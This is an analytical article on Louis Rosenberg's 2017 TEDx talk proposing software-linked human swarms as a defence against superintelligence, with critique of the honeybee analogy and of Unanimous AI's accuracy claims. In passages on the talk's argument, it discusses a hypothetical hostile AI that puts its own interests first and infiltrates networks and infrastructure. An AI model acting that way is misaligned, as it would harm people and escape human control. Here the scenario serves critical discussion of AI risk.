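# Louis Rosenberg's 2017 TEDx talk on human swarms as an answer to superintelligence

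## Honeybees, human swarms and the origins of the talk, 2014 to 2017

"New Hope for Humans in an A.I. World" is a talk that the engineer and entrepreneur Louis Rosenberg gave on 18 August 2017 at TEDxKC, an independently organised TED event in Kansas City. Rosenberg argued that a machine smarter than people is coming, and that people should respond by using software to form groups that think better than their members do alone. Such a machine is usually called a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all fields. Rosenberg calls the groups "swarms" and models them on honeybees.

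Rosenberg holds a doctorate from Stanford and in the early 1990s built Virtual Fixtures, an early augmented reality system, at a US Air Force laboratory, according to Danaylov (2015), in *Unanimous AI CEO Dr. Louis Rosenberg on Human Swarming*. Crowdsourcing Week's *Dr. Louis Rosenberg* reports that he founded the virtual reality company Immersion in 1993 and Unanimous AI in 2014. He invented the human swarm method he recommended in the talk, and Unanimous AI sells it. Rosenberg told Hess, in *Unanimous A.I. Uses Human Swarms to Make Scary-Accurate Predictions*, that business customers wanted swarms of consumers to judge film trailers and television advertisements.

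Biologists use the term swarm intelligence for the ability of some animal groups to make better decisions together than their members would alone, through continuous mutual feedback. The wisdom of crowds, by contrast, is the gain in accuracy from averaging or counting many separate judgements, without discussion. Rosenberg claims that people can have swarm intelligence too if software supplies the feedback. His company calls the result Swarm AI, or Artificial Swarm Intelligence. How well honeybees support his claim depends on what they actually do.

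### How a honeybee swarm picks a nest site

In late spring or early summer a strong colony divides. The queen leaves with about half the workers, and they cluster on a nearby branch, up to 10,000 bees in all, while a few hundred scouts look for a permanent home. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006) describes how the swarm chooses one. Thomas Seeley, a biologist at Cornell University, has studied the process for decades, building on observations that the German zoologist Martin Lindauer published in the 1950s.

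A scout that finds a promising hollow flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. She runs forward shaking her abdomen, circles back to her starting point and repeats the circuit. The angle of the run gives the direction of the site, and its duration gives the distance. The better she judges the site to be, the more circuits she dances. She might dance a hundred or more on her first return from an excellent site and perhaps a dozen for an acceptable one. Scouts that have no site of their own follow the dance and fly out to inspect the site, and they dance for it only if they also judge it worthy.

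Each scout keeps revisiting her site, and each time she returns to the swarm she dances about 15 fewer circuits. A bee that starts at 90 circuits will perform 315 in all before she stops, while one that starts at 30 will perform 45, so a threefold difference in the opening dance becomes a sevenfold difference in total advertising. New recruits then recruit others, and the better site's lead grows. Poor sites lose support because their dancers give up sooner and the supply of uncommitted scouts is limited.

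Rival groups also interfere with each other directly. A scout that meets a bee dancing for a different site may butt her with her head and give a short vibration, called the stop signal. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher, Schlegel and colleagues (2012) gave two swarms a choice between two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts pink or yellow according to the box they visited. While the swarms were still deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. It usually takes repeated signals to end a dance. In the team's mathematical model, this targeted inhibition prevents a deadlock when two sites are equally good.

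The contest ends when one site reaches a quorum of about 15 scouts present at once, which implies that roughly 150 are visiting it. The scouts then return to the cluster and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. Seeley, Visscher and Passino tested this by placing five identical boxes side by side, which spread the scouts thinly. Four swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes when there was only one box. The trigger is thus the number of scouts at a site, and preparations for flight can start while some bees are still dancing for another. The dancers usually agree within the hour or more that the warming takes. In the rare cases when they don't, the swarm takes off, cannot steer and has to settle again.

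### Rosenberg's figures and his contrast with voting

Rosenberg (2016), in *Super-Intelligence and the virtues of a "Hive Mind"*, writes that 300 to 500 scouts take part and that they reach the best decision 80% of the time. The scout figure is sound. Seeley gives "several hundred" in his papers, and the abstract of his May 2016 lecture, Linnaean Society of New York's *Collective Intelligence in Bees* (2016), has the same range as Rosenberg.

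The 80% figure needs more careful interpretation. It matches an experiment by Seeley and Buhrman (2001) on Appledore Island, off Maine, which is nearly treeless and offers swarms few nest sites besides the boxes researchers put out. Each swarm could choose between one excellent 40-litre box and four mediocre 15-litre ones. Four of the five swarms chose the excellent box, in one case about four hours after finding a mediocre one. In the fifth trial, scouts that had visited the excellent box hardly danced for it, for reasons the researchers could not determine, and the swarm chose a mediocre box.

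So the percentage stands for four successes in five attempts. Five swarms choosing at random would succeed exactly four times with a probability of 0.0064, so it is very likely that swarms choose with some skill. How often they succeed is much less certain, because the standard exact 95% confidence interval for four out of five runs from about 28% to over 99%. Seeley and Buhrman also cautioned that they had judged the quality of the boxes by the bees' preferences, assuming that what bees like is good for them. They compared the swarms with chance and did not measure how well a single scout would have done. The figure is slightly higher in Rosenberg's technical papers. Rosenberg (2016), in *Artificial Swarm Intelligence*, writes that bees arrive at the optimal decision "more than 80% of the time", and Rosenberg and Pescetelli (2017), in *Amplifying Prediction Accuracy using Swarm A.I.*, write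 "over 80%".

A larger difficulty with the lesson Rosenberg draws is that bee researchers describe swarms in nearly the opposite way. In the "Hive Mind" essay, he wrote that bees "negotiate and compromise while we polarize and entrench". Seeley, Visscher and Passino attribute the swarm's intelligence to "disagreement and contest, not consensus or compromise". In *Honeybee Democracy* (2012), an article in the student newspaper The Cornell Daily Sun, Seeley called stop signals "the dark side" of the process, and the article likens them to negative campaigning.

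Accounts of Seeley's work do not set swarms against votes either. The Linnaean Society abstract includes the phrase "vigorous debating, and fair voting". In a passage quoted in Goetzman's *How Bees Find a New Home* (2011), Seeley compares the process to a political election, with nest sites as candidates, dances as advertisements and uncommitted scouts as undecided voters. According to HuffPost, when Seeley applied lessons from bees to running his department at Cornell, he put final decisions to a secret ballot, which the writer points out bees do not use.

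Rosenberg's contrast is partly right. A poll counts each answer once, whereas scouts keep revising their support for hours in response to what other scouts do and what they find at the sites. But this difference does not show that feedback produces harmony where voting produces division. Carl Zimmer also notes in Smithsonian magazine's *The Secret Life of Bees* that all the scouts in a swarm want a good home, while people in a democracy may have competing interests. No interface can supply that shared goal. The analogy is therefore closer for a question such as who will win a match, where everyone wants the right answer, than for one on which people want different outcomes.

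### How UNU works

Rosenberg introduced Unanimous AI's online platform under the name UNUM in a conference paper, *Human Swarms, a real-time method for collective intelligence* (2015). The company later shortened the name to UNU. Swarm AI ran on this platform at the time of the talk.

People log in remotely and see a question with possible answers arranged around a puck. Each person controls a small magnet with a mouse or touchscreen and uses it to pull the puck towards an answer. A central server simulates the puck as a physical object with mass, damping and friction, so it responds to the sum of all the pulls and takes time to speed up, slow down or turn. Everyone watches the same puck. In at least one experiment, according to the "Hive Mind" essay, participants could see only the puck and their own magnet, and had to infer the group's opinions from how the puck moved.

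Rosenberg and Pescetelli explain that the software allows each person's pull to change every 200 milliseconds. The strength of the pull depends on the distance between magnet and puck, so a participant who stops adjusting as the puck moves loses influence. In their study of football predictions, groups of 25 to 31 people settled every question in under 60 seconds. A reporter who tried the system, in The Next Web's *Unanimous A.I. treats humans like bees to make better decisions* (2016), thought it felt a lot like a ouija board. Rosenberg told Hess that algorithms also track how people behave during a session to estimate how confident they are.

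Several features of UNU correspond to something in a honeybee swarm. Pulling on the magnet takes the place of the waggle dance. In the "Artificial Swarm Intelligence" paper, Rosenberg notes that a pull towards one answer also holds the puck back from answers on the other side, which he compares to the inhibition found in swarms and brains. A user's influence can fade, as a scout's dance does, but a scout dances longer for a better site, while a user's influence lasts as long as they keep up with the puck, which takes attention and a steady hand as well as conviction.

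UNU has no equivalent of the scout bee's inspection trip. Seeley, Visscher and Passino credit much of the swarm's accuracy to the fact that scouts show no tendency to imitate and check each site for themselves, which stops one bee's mistake from spreading. A UNU participant has less than a minute and no new evidence except the movement of the puck. Rosenberg told Hess that people may change their position when they see that another option has more support, and insisted that this is flexibility and not just going along with the majority. He may be right, but those people are responding to an option's popularity, whereas a recruited scout inspects the site itself.

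The group is also limited to answers set before the puck moves. The person asking may supply them, or participants may type in suggestions, which UNU then offers in batches. Rosenberg told Hess that the company never shows more than six choices at once because people find a longer list overwhelming. For quantities, the puck travels along a number line, so a group can land on a value that nobody named, but only within a preset range. Honeybee scouts, by contrast, find their own options, often a dozen or more, and Seeley, Visscher and Passino consider that wide search one of the main reasons swarms decide well.

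### The argument before the talk

Rosenberg published the main claims of his 2017 talk two years earlier, in *Human Swarming and the future of Collective Intelligence* (Rosenberg, 2015), a July post on a blog about the future of technology. The company was then 18 months into developing its platform, according to the post. Rosenberg wrote that polls are "polarizing" because they bring out differences and encourage people to hold on to their positions, while swarms help a group find what its members have in common. He offered some early prediction results as evidence that swarms are accurate, but no comparable evidence that polls drive people apart.

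In the same essay, Rosenberg called human swarming "a safer form of A.I." because it produces a new intelligence while keeping people inside it. He reasoned that an intelligence formed from human input is highly likely to pursue aims that accord with human values and interests, however clever it becomes. In his view, a purely artificial intelligence offers no such assurance, and nobody can stop researchers from building one. He hoped that billions of connected brains might stay "one step ahead of the machines". That November, in the interview with Danaylov, he was more modest, saying that swarming might amplify human intelligence enough to "buy us some time".

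By February 2016, in the "Hive Mind" essay, Rosenberg had come to describe superintelligence as something people might create by joining together. He argued that a single bee cannot even consider a problem as complex as choosing a home, but a swarm can solve it. If people could form similar swarms, they might gain intelligence in a similar way and solve problems that no individual can now conceive. Such a system would be a collective superintelligence in the strict sense, one made up of many smaller minds. Rosenberg often uses the phrase more loosely, for any group that outperforms its members. A group of sports fans can meet this much lower standard without coming close to the strict one.

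The step from bees to superintelligence is the weakest in the essay. Seeley and Buhrman attribute the swarm's success to parallel work, because hundreds of scouts can examine more sites, and examine them more thoroughly, than one bee could. People might well achieve a similar gain in coverage. But that gives little reason to expect a group to have thoughts that no member could have, especially when somebody has to write down every option before the group begins.

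Rosenberg himself raised a problem with the safety argument. He opens the "Hive Mind" essay by asking how societies of mostly moral people end up with war, pollution and climate change. If they do, human input doesn't guarantee humane results. Rosenberg blamed the methods by which groups decide, above all polls, and cited an 18-person experiment with a shared bonus in which a swarm avoided a selfish outcome that a survey had produced. This makes the alignment of a human swarm depend on how well swarming works. In the body of the essay, Rosenberg credits the evidence for that to the "recently published studies" of a "Silicon Valley startup", which he founded, according to the biographical note at the end.

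## The talk of August 2017, its argument and its reception

TEDxKC held its ninth annual event on Friday 18 August 2017 at the Kauffman Center for the Performing Arts, with the theme "Perspective: Where You Stand Matters". The event sold out, with an audience of more than 4,000 according to a press release from Unanimous AI (2017). The video, Rosenberg's *New Hope For Humans In An A.I. World* (2017), appeared on YouTube on 7 September, with a description suggesting that swarm technology "could be our best defense against the emerging dangers of AI". No full transcript was found, so the quotations below from the talk come from two accounts by the company and a local news report.

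### The argument in six steps

Rosenberg began by congratulating his listeners on belonging to the most intelligent species on Earth, and told them that things were about to change, according to Startland News' *TEDxKC speaker Louis Rosenberg* (2017). His argument then ran roughly as follows:

1. An "alien intelligence" smarter than people is on its way. It will be a sentient AI, born in a research laboratory at Google, Facebook or a leading university. Experts think it could be decades away, but that does not lessen the danger.
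2. Nothing suggests that it will be friendly. It will have values of its own, and "if it behaves anything like we do" it will put its own interests first, at the expense of every other creature.
3. Its arrival will put people under evolutionary pressure. They must get much smarter or "lose our position as the top intelligence in our environment".
4. Other species have already solved this problem by thinking together. Birds flock, fish school and bees swarm because they are smarter that way.
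5. People combine their views badly, through votes and polls that entrench their differences. Software could instead link them in real time, with feedback loops so tight that "a new intelligence forms".
6. The new intelligence will draw on people's values and morals as well as their knowledge, so it will be aligned with human interests.

Unanimous AI's accounts state the claim about alignment in the company's own words rather than quoting Rosenberg. In August the company wrote that Swarm AI would create a superintelligence that "will be inherently aligned with our interests". The press release of 21 September changed "will be" to "is", crediting an existing product with a property that the company had earlier predicted. As evidence that swarming works, Rosenberg told the audience that groups average "about 130% amplification in intelligence" over their members. He hoped such groups might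 eventually solve poverty and inequality.

### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

Rosenberg fears a machine that would outthink humanity in general, but the superintelligence he offers in reply can be much more modest. In a spring 2018 interview with Byron Reese for the podcast Voices in AI, he explained that by superintelligence "we mean that the brain of brains is smarter together" than the individual brains would be on their own. This definition would include two people who solve a crossword better together than apart.

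The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the debate, defines the term much more strictly. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes his definition, which requires a superintelligence to think far better than people "in virtually all domains of interest". His definition of collective superintelligence, reproduced on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, requires a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Companies and universities are also cognitive systems, so a swarm would have to perform far better than they do to qualify.

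Reese asked how to build a human superintelligence a million times smarter than any individual. Rosenberg replied that his groups were significantly smarter than their members, but not a thousand or a million times smarter. He expected larger swarms and better software to eventually produce gains of "thousands of times", citing how much honeybees gain from swarming.

*SRG 4*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists well-organised networks of intelligent agents among his paths to superintelligence, alongside biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a corporation can far exceed any one person at work that divides into human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone. But no number of people could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would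 probably have failed to invent general relativity. Rosenberg's argument depends on swarms overcoming these limits, because the machine they would compete with may not share them.

### How a swarm would protect people

Startland News summarised Rosenberg's hope as a species "quick-witted enough to fend off" artificial intelligence, but none of the accounts explains how a swarm would keep people safe. Intelligence alone would not give even a superintelligent swarm the power to detect a hostile machine or shut it down.

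Rosenberg's own description of the threat makes the gap more serious. In *The Rise of the Human Hive Mind*, an undated essay that makes much the same case as the talk, he imagines an AI "able to infiltrate our computer networks and permeate our critical infrastructure". Human swarms meet on computer networks, so such a machine could disconnect the members or feed them false information. The essay offers no defence against either.

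The animals he uses as models are not reassuring here. In the same essay he observes that humans "vigorously dominated Earth's other species", which include those that swarm, flock and school. Swarming helps honeybees choose a good hollow, but it has not stopped people from keeping them in hives and taking their honey. If people are to a future machine what bees are to people, the precedent suggests that swarming will not stop the machine from dominating them.

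Speed also favours the machine. *Superintelligence 5*, another post from the reading group, summarises Bostrom's case that digital minds could use components ten million times faster than neurons, copy themselves at will and perhaps share memories. It adds that companies and governments tend to be slower than the people in them. UNU could settle a question in under a minute, but somebody first had to gather the people and write the question.

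Machines could also form groups. Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, describes a popular argument that AI agents will become a collective superintelligence because humans achieve together what no individual could. Holme finds this argument unconvincing because groups also have mechanisms of "collective stupidity". Either view is a problem for Rosenberg's argument, because machines can also become superintelligent by linking minds if the method works reliably, and people lose the defence he promised them if it does not.

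A more modest case for swarming would avoid most of these problems. Swarming might help groups make wiser decisions about which AI systems to build and how to control them, before a dangerous one exists. Swarms would then only have to improve on present committees, not outthink a superintelligence. But Rosenberg told his audience that "an alien will arrive", and the accounts of the talk do not mention prevention.

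### Human members and humane aims

Rosenberg's claim about alignment is somewhat persuasive. A machine may acquire aims that nobody chose, but people in a swarm still have their consciences and can stop pulling the puck if they dislike where it is heading.

In the talk, Rosenberg expected a machine to harm other creatures if it behaved like people. A superintelligence that faithfully carried human values would behave that way. In his "Hive Mind" essay, he concedes that mostly moral people produce wars and pollution, and he quotes the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr's verdict that a group is "more ruthless in the pursuit of its ends than the individual". Nick Bostrom, in a passage collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*, warns that a society with greater collective intelligence is not necessarily better off, or even wiser.

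Before the talk, Rosenberg had written a novel, *Monkey Room*, which a Lifeboat Foundation biography describes as a warning about a hive mind that becomes sentient once phones and computers have connected millions of people. According to the biography, the novel was the premise for Swarm AI. In the talk he promised an emergent intelligence "with its own personality and intellect". If a hive mind can have a personality that none of its members has, he needs a reason to think it will still share their values.

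Reese raised a rioting mob as a counterexample. Rosenberg agreed that a mob has an emergent personality, and a bad one, but he classed mobs as herds, in which one frightened animal bolts and the rest follow, perhaps over a cliff. The members of a swarm all act at the same time, without leaders or followers, and the result is closer to deliberation.

This distinction is reasonable, but UNU does not fit entirely on either side of it. Everyone sees the puck start to move and can follow it. Ashley Hamer, a host of Curiosity Daily's *Can Swarm Intelligence Solve Humanity's Biggest Problems?*, tried the platform and found that groups got a higher "brainpower score" the faster they converged, and lost credits if they failed to converge. She gave the example of a user who favours Nikola Tesla as the greatest scientist but decides to "go with the crowd" as the puck heads for Einstein. This is harmless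 in a parlour game, but rewarding quick agreement gives people a reason to follow one another, which is the behaviour Rosenberg attributes to herds.

### The shared-bonus experiment

Rosenberg replies that groups go astray because they rely on votes and polls. He draws on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act sensibly ruin something they share. In the standard example, herders keep adding cattle to a common pasture until it is overrun. He also cites Dylan Selterman of the University of Maryland, who let psychology students secretly ask for 2 or 6 points of extra credit. Nobody would get any if more than 10% asked for 6, and more than 10% did.

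Unanimous AI ran a version with 18 people recruited online, who were each paid $1.00 to take part. They could ask for a bonus of $0.30 or $0.90, but if more than 25% of them asked for the larger sum, nobody would get a bonus. In a blind survey, 12 people (67%) asked for $0.90, when the rule allowed only four. The company then repeated the test on UNU, where each person would get whichever sum they were pulling towards at the end. There, 24% of the pull went towards $0.90 and 70% towards $0.30, with 6% abstaining. Rosenberg concluded that the group had avoided the tragedy of the commons.

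The fall from 67% to 24% is large enough that something evidently made people more restrained, but the design cannot show that it was the swarm, because the survey came first. Rosenberg does not mention whether the participants knew that their survey answers had cost them the bonus. If they did, they had a strong reason to ask for less the second time. Even if they didn't, they had had longer to think about the catch. The company could have tested for this by surveying the same people again or by having another group swarm first.

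The 24% is also only just under the limit. The survey counted people, but the 24% is a share of the total pull, which on UNU depends partly on how well each person handles the magnet. Four people out of 18 would be 22% and five would be 28%, so the figure can't be a head count. Five people pulling slightly less hard than the others could produce it, and five requests in the survey would have made the group fail. Leaving out the abstentions raises the share to about 25.5%, just over the limit.

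The result also does not show that people became selfless. If all 18 had chosen the smaller sum, they would have collected $5.40 in total. With four taking $0.90 and fourteen taking $0.30, they would collect $7.80. A group that ends just below the limit therefore earns more in total, but the extra goes to the members who asked for more.

More importantly for Rosenberg's reply, the experiment did not compare swarming with voting. In the survey, each person claimed a private share, much as herders do when they overgraze a common pasture, and nobody voted on a rule for the group. If the company had asked the 18 people to vote on whether everyone should take $0.30, they might well have agreed at once. Rosenberg accepts in the essay that democratic government has so far been the most successful way of handling such dilemmas.

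In the Voices in AI interview, he made a better argument against voting. In his example, five friends are choosing a restaurant. Two vote for Indian food and the others for three different cuisines, so Indian wins, even if the other three hate it. In a swarm, he said, those three would shift their pull as the puck moved towards Indian food, and the group might settle on Italian, which everyone can accept. This is a fair criticism of elections that count only first choices, but a weaker one of voting in general, because the friends would choose the same restaurant if they could mark every option they can live with on the ballot.

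The experiment also had no outsiders, so it did not test how a group treats them. Niebuhr's complaint is about groups that pursue their own ends ruthlessly, and a group can share a bonus fairly among its members while treating everyone else badly. Mistreatment of outsiders is the more pressing danger for a superintelligence made up of only some people.

One group of 18 can show that a swarm may sometimes do better than a blind survey, but Rosenberg drew broader conclusions from this research. In Futurism's *Interview With Dr. Louis Rosenberg, Founder Of Unanimous A.I*, from about June 2017, he took it to mean that hive minds of thousands or even millions of people are "likely to be highly moral". On Curiosity Daily he spoke of "swarms of people" that had solved the problem, which implies more than one group. He may have had further tests in mind, but he gave no numbers, and he did call the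 research preliminary.

### Sentience

Rosenberg describes the coming machine as sentient, meaning capable of experience, and goes straight from there to the claim that it will have interests of its own. His argument doesn't need the machine to be sentient, because a machine with no inner life could still pursue a harmful aim skilfully. Bostrom's definition concerns how well a system performs, not whether it feels anything. Rosenberg's own definition of intelligence, which he gave Reese, doesn't require experience either. It describes a system that takes in noisy information and uses it to make decisions, form opinions and solve problems, ideally creatively and by learning.

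Including sentience weakens Rosenberg's case for concern. Listeners who doubt that a computer could ever be conscious can dismiss the whole threat, and those who accept the warning may wait for signs of consciousness when they should be watching a system's capabilities and goals.

### Reception

Startland News published its report on 23 August, in a series on memorable quotes from the event's speakers. The report is a short summary and does not assess the argument. It quotes Rosenberg's remark that honeybees watching humans elect leaders or resolve conflicts "might think we're the primitive ones".

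The company's press release gives more space to praise, reporting that the Global AI Achievement Awards had recently named Rosenberg AI Person of the Year and that the award committee called Swarm AI "the single best hope we have for keeping humans relevant". The Lifeboat Foundation's biography dates the award to 2016, so it cannot have been a response to the talk. The organiser was probably Awards.AI, which the software company Conversica (2017) named when it announced that its sales assistant had won a Global Achievement Award for enterprise AI. Qwoted's *The global annual achievement awards for artificial intelligence 2021* lists both AI Person of the Year and AI Alarmist of the Year among the categories for a later year. An industry prize is some evidence of Rosenberg's standing in business, but it does little to support a claim about the survival of humanity.

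On 20 February 2018 Curiosity Daily released its episode with Rosenberg and listed the talk among the further resources. The host Cody Gough introduced the subject by asking listeners to imagine a global hive mind of millions of people, in nearly the same words as the video's description, and Hamer added that this was "science fact". The swarms for which Rosenberg then gave figures had 20 and 50 members. Gough asked whether the comparison with bees holds, since human brains are much more complex. Rosenberg answered that bees gain so much from swarming that people should expect to gain too, and the hosts didn't press him.

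There seems to be no published response to the talk from AI safety researchers, and very little independent criticism. This is weak evidence about the argument's merits, since a specialist could have ignored the talk for many reasons. But it means that Rosenberg's case went largely untested in public, and that most of what is in print about the talk comes from the company or from people who had invited him to speak.

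TED later released a shortened version of the talk as *How to build a human hive mind?*, an episode of the podcast TEDx Shorts. The episode's undated listing advertises "a glimpse at our own higher levels of collaboration" and does not mention artificial intelligence.

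## What the company's figures showed, 2016 to 2019

The accounts of the talk mention no study for Rosenberg's figure of "about 130% amplification in intelligence". It probably comes from the football paper that he and Pescetelli gave at a London conference three weeks later. Their participants predicted English Premier League matches with 55% accuracy alone and 72% accuracy as swarms. Rosenberg and Pescetelli called this "131% amplification in predictive accuracy".

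The swarms were 72% accurate and their average member 55%, so the swarms' accuracy was 131% of the average member's, an increase of 31%. Most listeners would take the talk's wording to mean that a group becomes more than twice as intelligent as its members, but a 131% increase would have taken the fans from 55% to 127%, which is impossible. The company later used the normal wording. *Dense Neural Network used to Amplify the Forecasting Accuracy*, by Willcox, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes the same football result as a "31% increase in accuracy". *Artificial Swarm Intelligence amplifies accuracy when predicting financial markets* (Rosenberg, Pescetelli and Willcox, 2017) calls a rise from 61% to 77% a 26% increase. In the talk's terms that would be 126%, so Rosenberg may have been averaging several studies.

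The word "intelligence" is also a stretch. The football result shows how well a group pooled its members' knowledge of one sport, but Rosenberg's own definition of intelligence includes creative problem-solving, which predicting a match does not require.

### The football study and its missing comparison

Each week for five weeks in 2016, Rosenberg and Pescetelli paid 25 to 31 self-described fans $2.50 each to predict ten Premier League matches. The fans answered an online survey alone and then made the same predictions together on UNU. They could choose either team or a draw, which is how about a quarter of the league's matches end. The researchers compared these predictions with those of SAM, a computer model from the University of Salford whose forecasts the BBC published. Over 50 matches, the swarms got 36 right, SAM got 32 and the average fan got between 27 and 28.

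This is a respectable score, especially as 94% of the participants were Americans following a foreign league. But a lead of four matches over SAM could easily be luck. For the lead over the average fan, Rosenberg and Pescetelli reported z = -1.78 and p = .03. That p-value is one-sided, so it doesn't account for the possibility of the swarm doing worse. The more usual two-sided test gives about .075, above the conventional threshold of .05. However, their formula treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of matches. Comparing them match by match might have given stronger evidence.

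Rosenberg and Pescetelli compared the swarm with its average member, not with a vote by the same people, so even a much larger sample would not have shown that feedback made the difference. Votes usually beat the average voter too. If 29 people each have a 55% chance of answering a two-way question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 71% of the time without anyone seeing another person's answer. Real fans read the same news and share some of the same misjudgements, and a football match has three possible results, so an actual vote might have done worse. But the wisdom of crowds alone can produce a gain of this size. The researchers already had every fan's private survey answers and could have counted them as votes.

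An earlier study that Rosenberg and Pescetelli cite has the same gap and a much smaller sample. Its 75 amateur fans predicted ten American college bowl games against the point spread, a handicap bookmakers set to make both sides of a bet roughly equal. The fans averaged 50% correct on their own, and their swarm got seven games right. Someone tossing a coin would get seven or more right about 17% of the time.

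Willcox and colleagues set a harder test by comparing swarms with betting odds, which already combine the judgement of many people. Groups of 28 to 43 fans predicted 238 professional basketball games over 25 weeks. The teams they picked won 71.8% of the time, whereas the odds implied 66.5%. The researchers put the probability of such a lead arising by chance at about 3%. This is some of the company's better evidence, though it compares the swarm with what the odds implied rather than with how often the favourites actually won.

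The evidence of profit is weaker. In a simulation that bet on every pick, $100 grew to $124.74, but the 90% confidence interval ran from a loss of about 7% to a gain of about 62%. A strategy that used a neural network to choose which picks to bet on returned 57%, but its advantage over betting on every game was not statistically significant.

### The Kentucky Derby and other public forecasts

The company's best-known success began when the technology site TechRepublic challenged it to predict the first four horses in the 2016 Kentucky Derby, in order. A swarm of twenty handicappers, according to the racing journalist Finley, chose Nyquist, Exaggerator, Gun Runner and Mohaymen, and the four horses finished first to fourth in that order. The bet paid about 540 to 1. TechRepublic's reporter had published the picks before the race.

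Twenty horses can fill the first four places in 116,280 different ways, so a payout of 540 to 1 suggests that bettors already considered this order one of the likelier ones. The swarm's correct pick was still remarkable, but other bettors had not overlooked that order.

The success earned the company an official partnership with the Churchill Downs racetrack for the 2017 race, but the same method failed that year. Morris (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Fails on Kentucky Derby Predictions*, reports that the swarm's first three choices finished fourth, eighth and tenth. The winner, Always Dreaming, was its fourth choice. Lookin at Lee, a longshot, came second, but no expert in the swarm had expected it to do well, so the swarm had no insight about that horse to combine.

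Rosenberg had warned before the race that "there's always luck involved", according to BizTech Magazine (2017). Afterwards, Unanimous AI wrote in *Swarming the Kentucky Derby* that "some outcomes are just not predictable". It added that the swarm had named two of the first four finishers, while its average expert had named 1.6, again comparing the swarm with its average member. In a later essay for VentureBeat, Rosenberg accepted that the 2016 win involved some luck but insisted that it "was not random chance". He is probably right that skill helped, but he didn't mention the 2017 race.

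The company was also selective in its *2016 Year in Predictions* (2016), which lists seven successes. Some are impressive, such as a midseason forecast in the Boston Globe that the Chicago Cubs would beat the Cleveland Indians in baseball's World Series. Others were easier, such as a quarter-point rise in interest rates, when most observers expected some increase. The list opens by citing Donald Trump's election as an event that experts had struggled to predict, but leaves out the company's own election forecast. After the vote, Unanimous AI reported that its final swarm had expected Hillary Clinton to win the popular vote by 3.7 points. She won it by about 2 points but lost the presidency. The forecast was reasonable on the popular vote but did not anticipate Trump's victory.

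Yet in September 2017, in the press release about the TEDx talk, Unanimous AI credited UNU with correctly predicting "even the rise of Donald Trump". The claim goes back to the company's post *A Swarm Intelligence Predicted the Rise of Donald Trump*, published about eleven months before the presidential election, which concerned Trump's popularity among the Republican candidates. Many readers of the press release would assume that the claim was about the presidential election. In the same release, the company mentioned the successful Derby forecast but omitted the failure four months earlier.

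Revised forecasts make the record harder to score. In late November 2017 UNU's forecast for TIME magazine's Person of the Year was Vladimir Putin, according to ZME Science, but by 4 December, two days before the announcement, it had changed to the #MeToo campaign. A later election forecast was clearer and better. Unanimous AI (2020) named the winner in all eleven battleground states it covered, using swarms held in September. This is a good result, though less impressive than eleven separate successes because states tend to swing together. The company's publicity does not provide a full list of forecasts, fixed in advance, from which a reader could work out how often swarms are right.

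### Swarms against votes

The company moved from sport to medicine with *Artificial Swarm Intelligence employed to Amplify Diagnostic Accuracy in Radiology* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2018), in which eight radiologists judged 50 chest X-rays for pneumonia. They were 73% accurate individually and 82% accurate as a swarm. CheXNet, a diagnostic program from Stanford University, was 60% accurate. Four of the paper's six authors worked for the company, and the paper again included no comparison with a majority vote.

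In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2019), Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues repeated the X-ray test with 13 radiologists in two groups. Their team included several company employees and doctors from Stanford and Duke universities.

Sixty-one student teams at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), where Rosenberg had once been a professor, took a test called Reading the Mind in the Eyes. Test-takers look at photographs of people's eyes and judge what emotion each person is feeling. *Enhancing Group Social Perceptiveness through a Swarm-based Decision-Making Platform*, by Askay, Metcalf and colleagues, is the fullest report. Two of its four authors worked for Unanimous AI.

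Willcox and Rosenberg, who both worked at the company, wrote the third study, *Swarm Intelligence Amplifies the IQ of Collaborating Teams*. They recruited five groups of six to ten people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them six puzzles from Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Vote" means the answer that most members of the group had chosen individually.

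| Test | Average member | Vote | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 76% | 80% | 84% |
| Emotions in eyes, ties count as wrong | 68.5% | 74.1% | 84.7% |
| Emotions in eyes, ties earn part marks | 68.5% | 80.7% | 84.7% |
| Intelligence-test puzzles, ties count as wrong | 53.7% | 56.7% | 76.7% |

Swarms beat votes every time, which the football study could not show. But voting often accounts for much of the improvement over individuals, including half of it in the X-ray study. The Cal Poly result depends heavily on how the researchers treated ties. The small teams' votes tied on 12% of the questions, while swarms failed to settle on an answer to only 0.6%. Counting every tie as an error makes voting look less accurate than it could be, since a team could toss a coin between the leading answers. Askay and colleagues therefore also gave tied votes partial credit, which on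 average gives the same score as a coin toss. On that fairer measure, voting accounts for about three quarters of the gain and swarming adds four percentage points.

The four-point gain may slightly overstate the swarm's advantage, because only 266 of the 302 students completed the individual survey, so some votes drew on fewer people than the swarms they were compared with. Still, it is a real improvement, and the researchers found that chance was unlikely to explain it. *Amplifying the Collective Intelligence of Teams with Swarm AI*, a shorter paper on the Cal Poly research by Askay, Metcalf and colleagues, shows that swarms also outscored the best individual in each team, by an average of 29.5 correct answers to 28.1, which is much harder than outscoring the average member.

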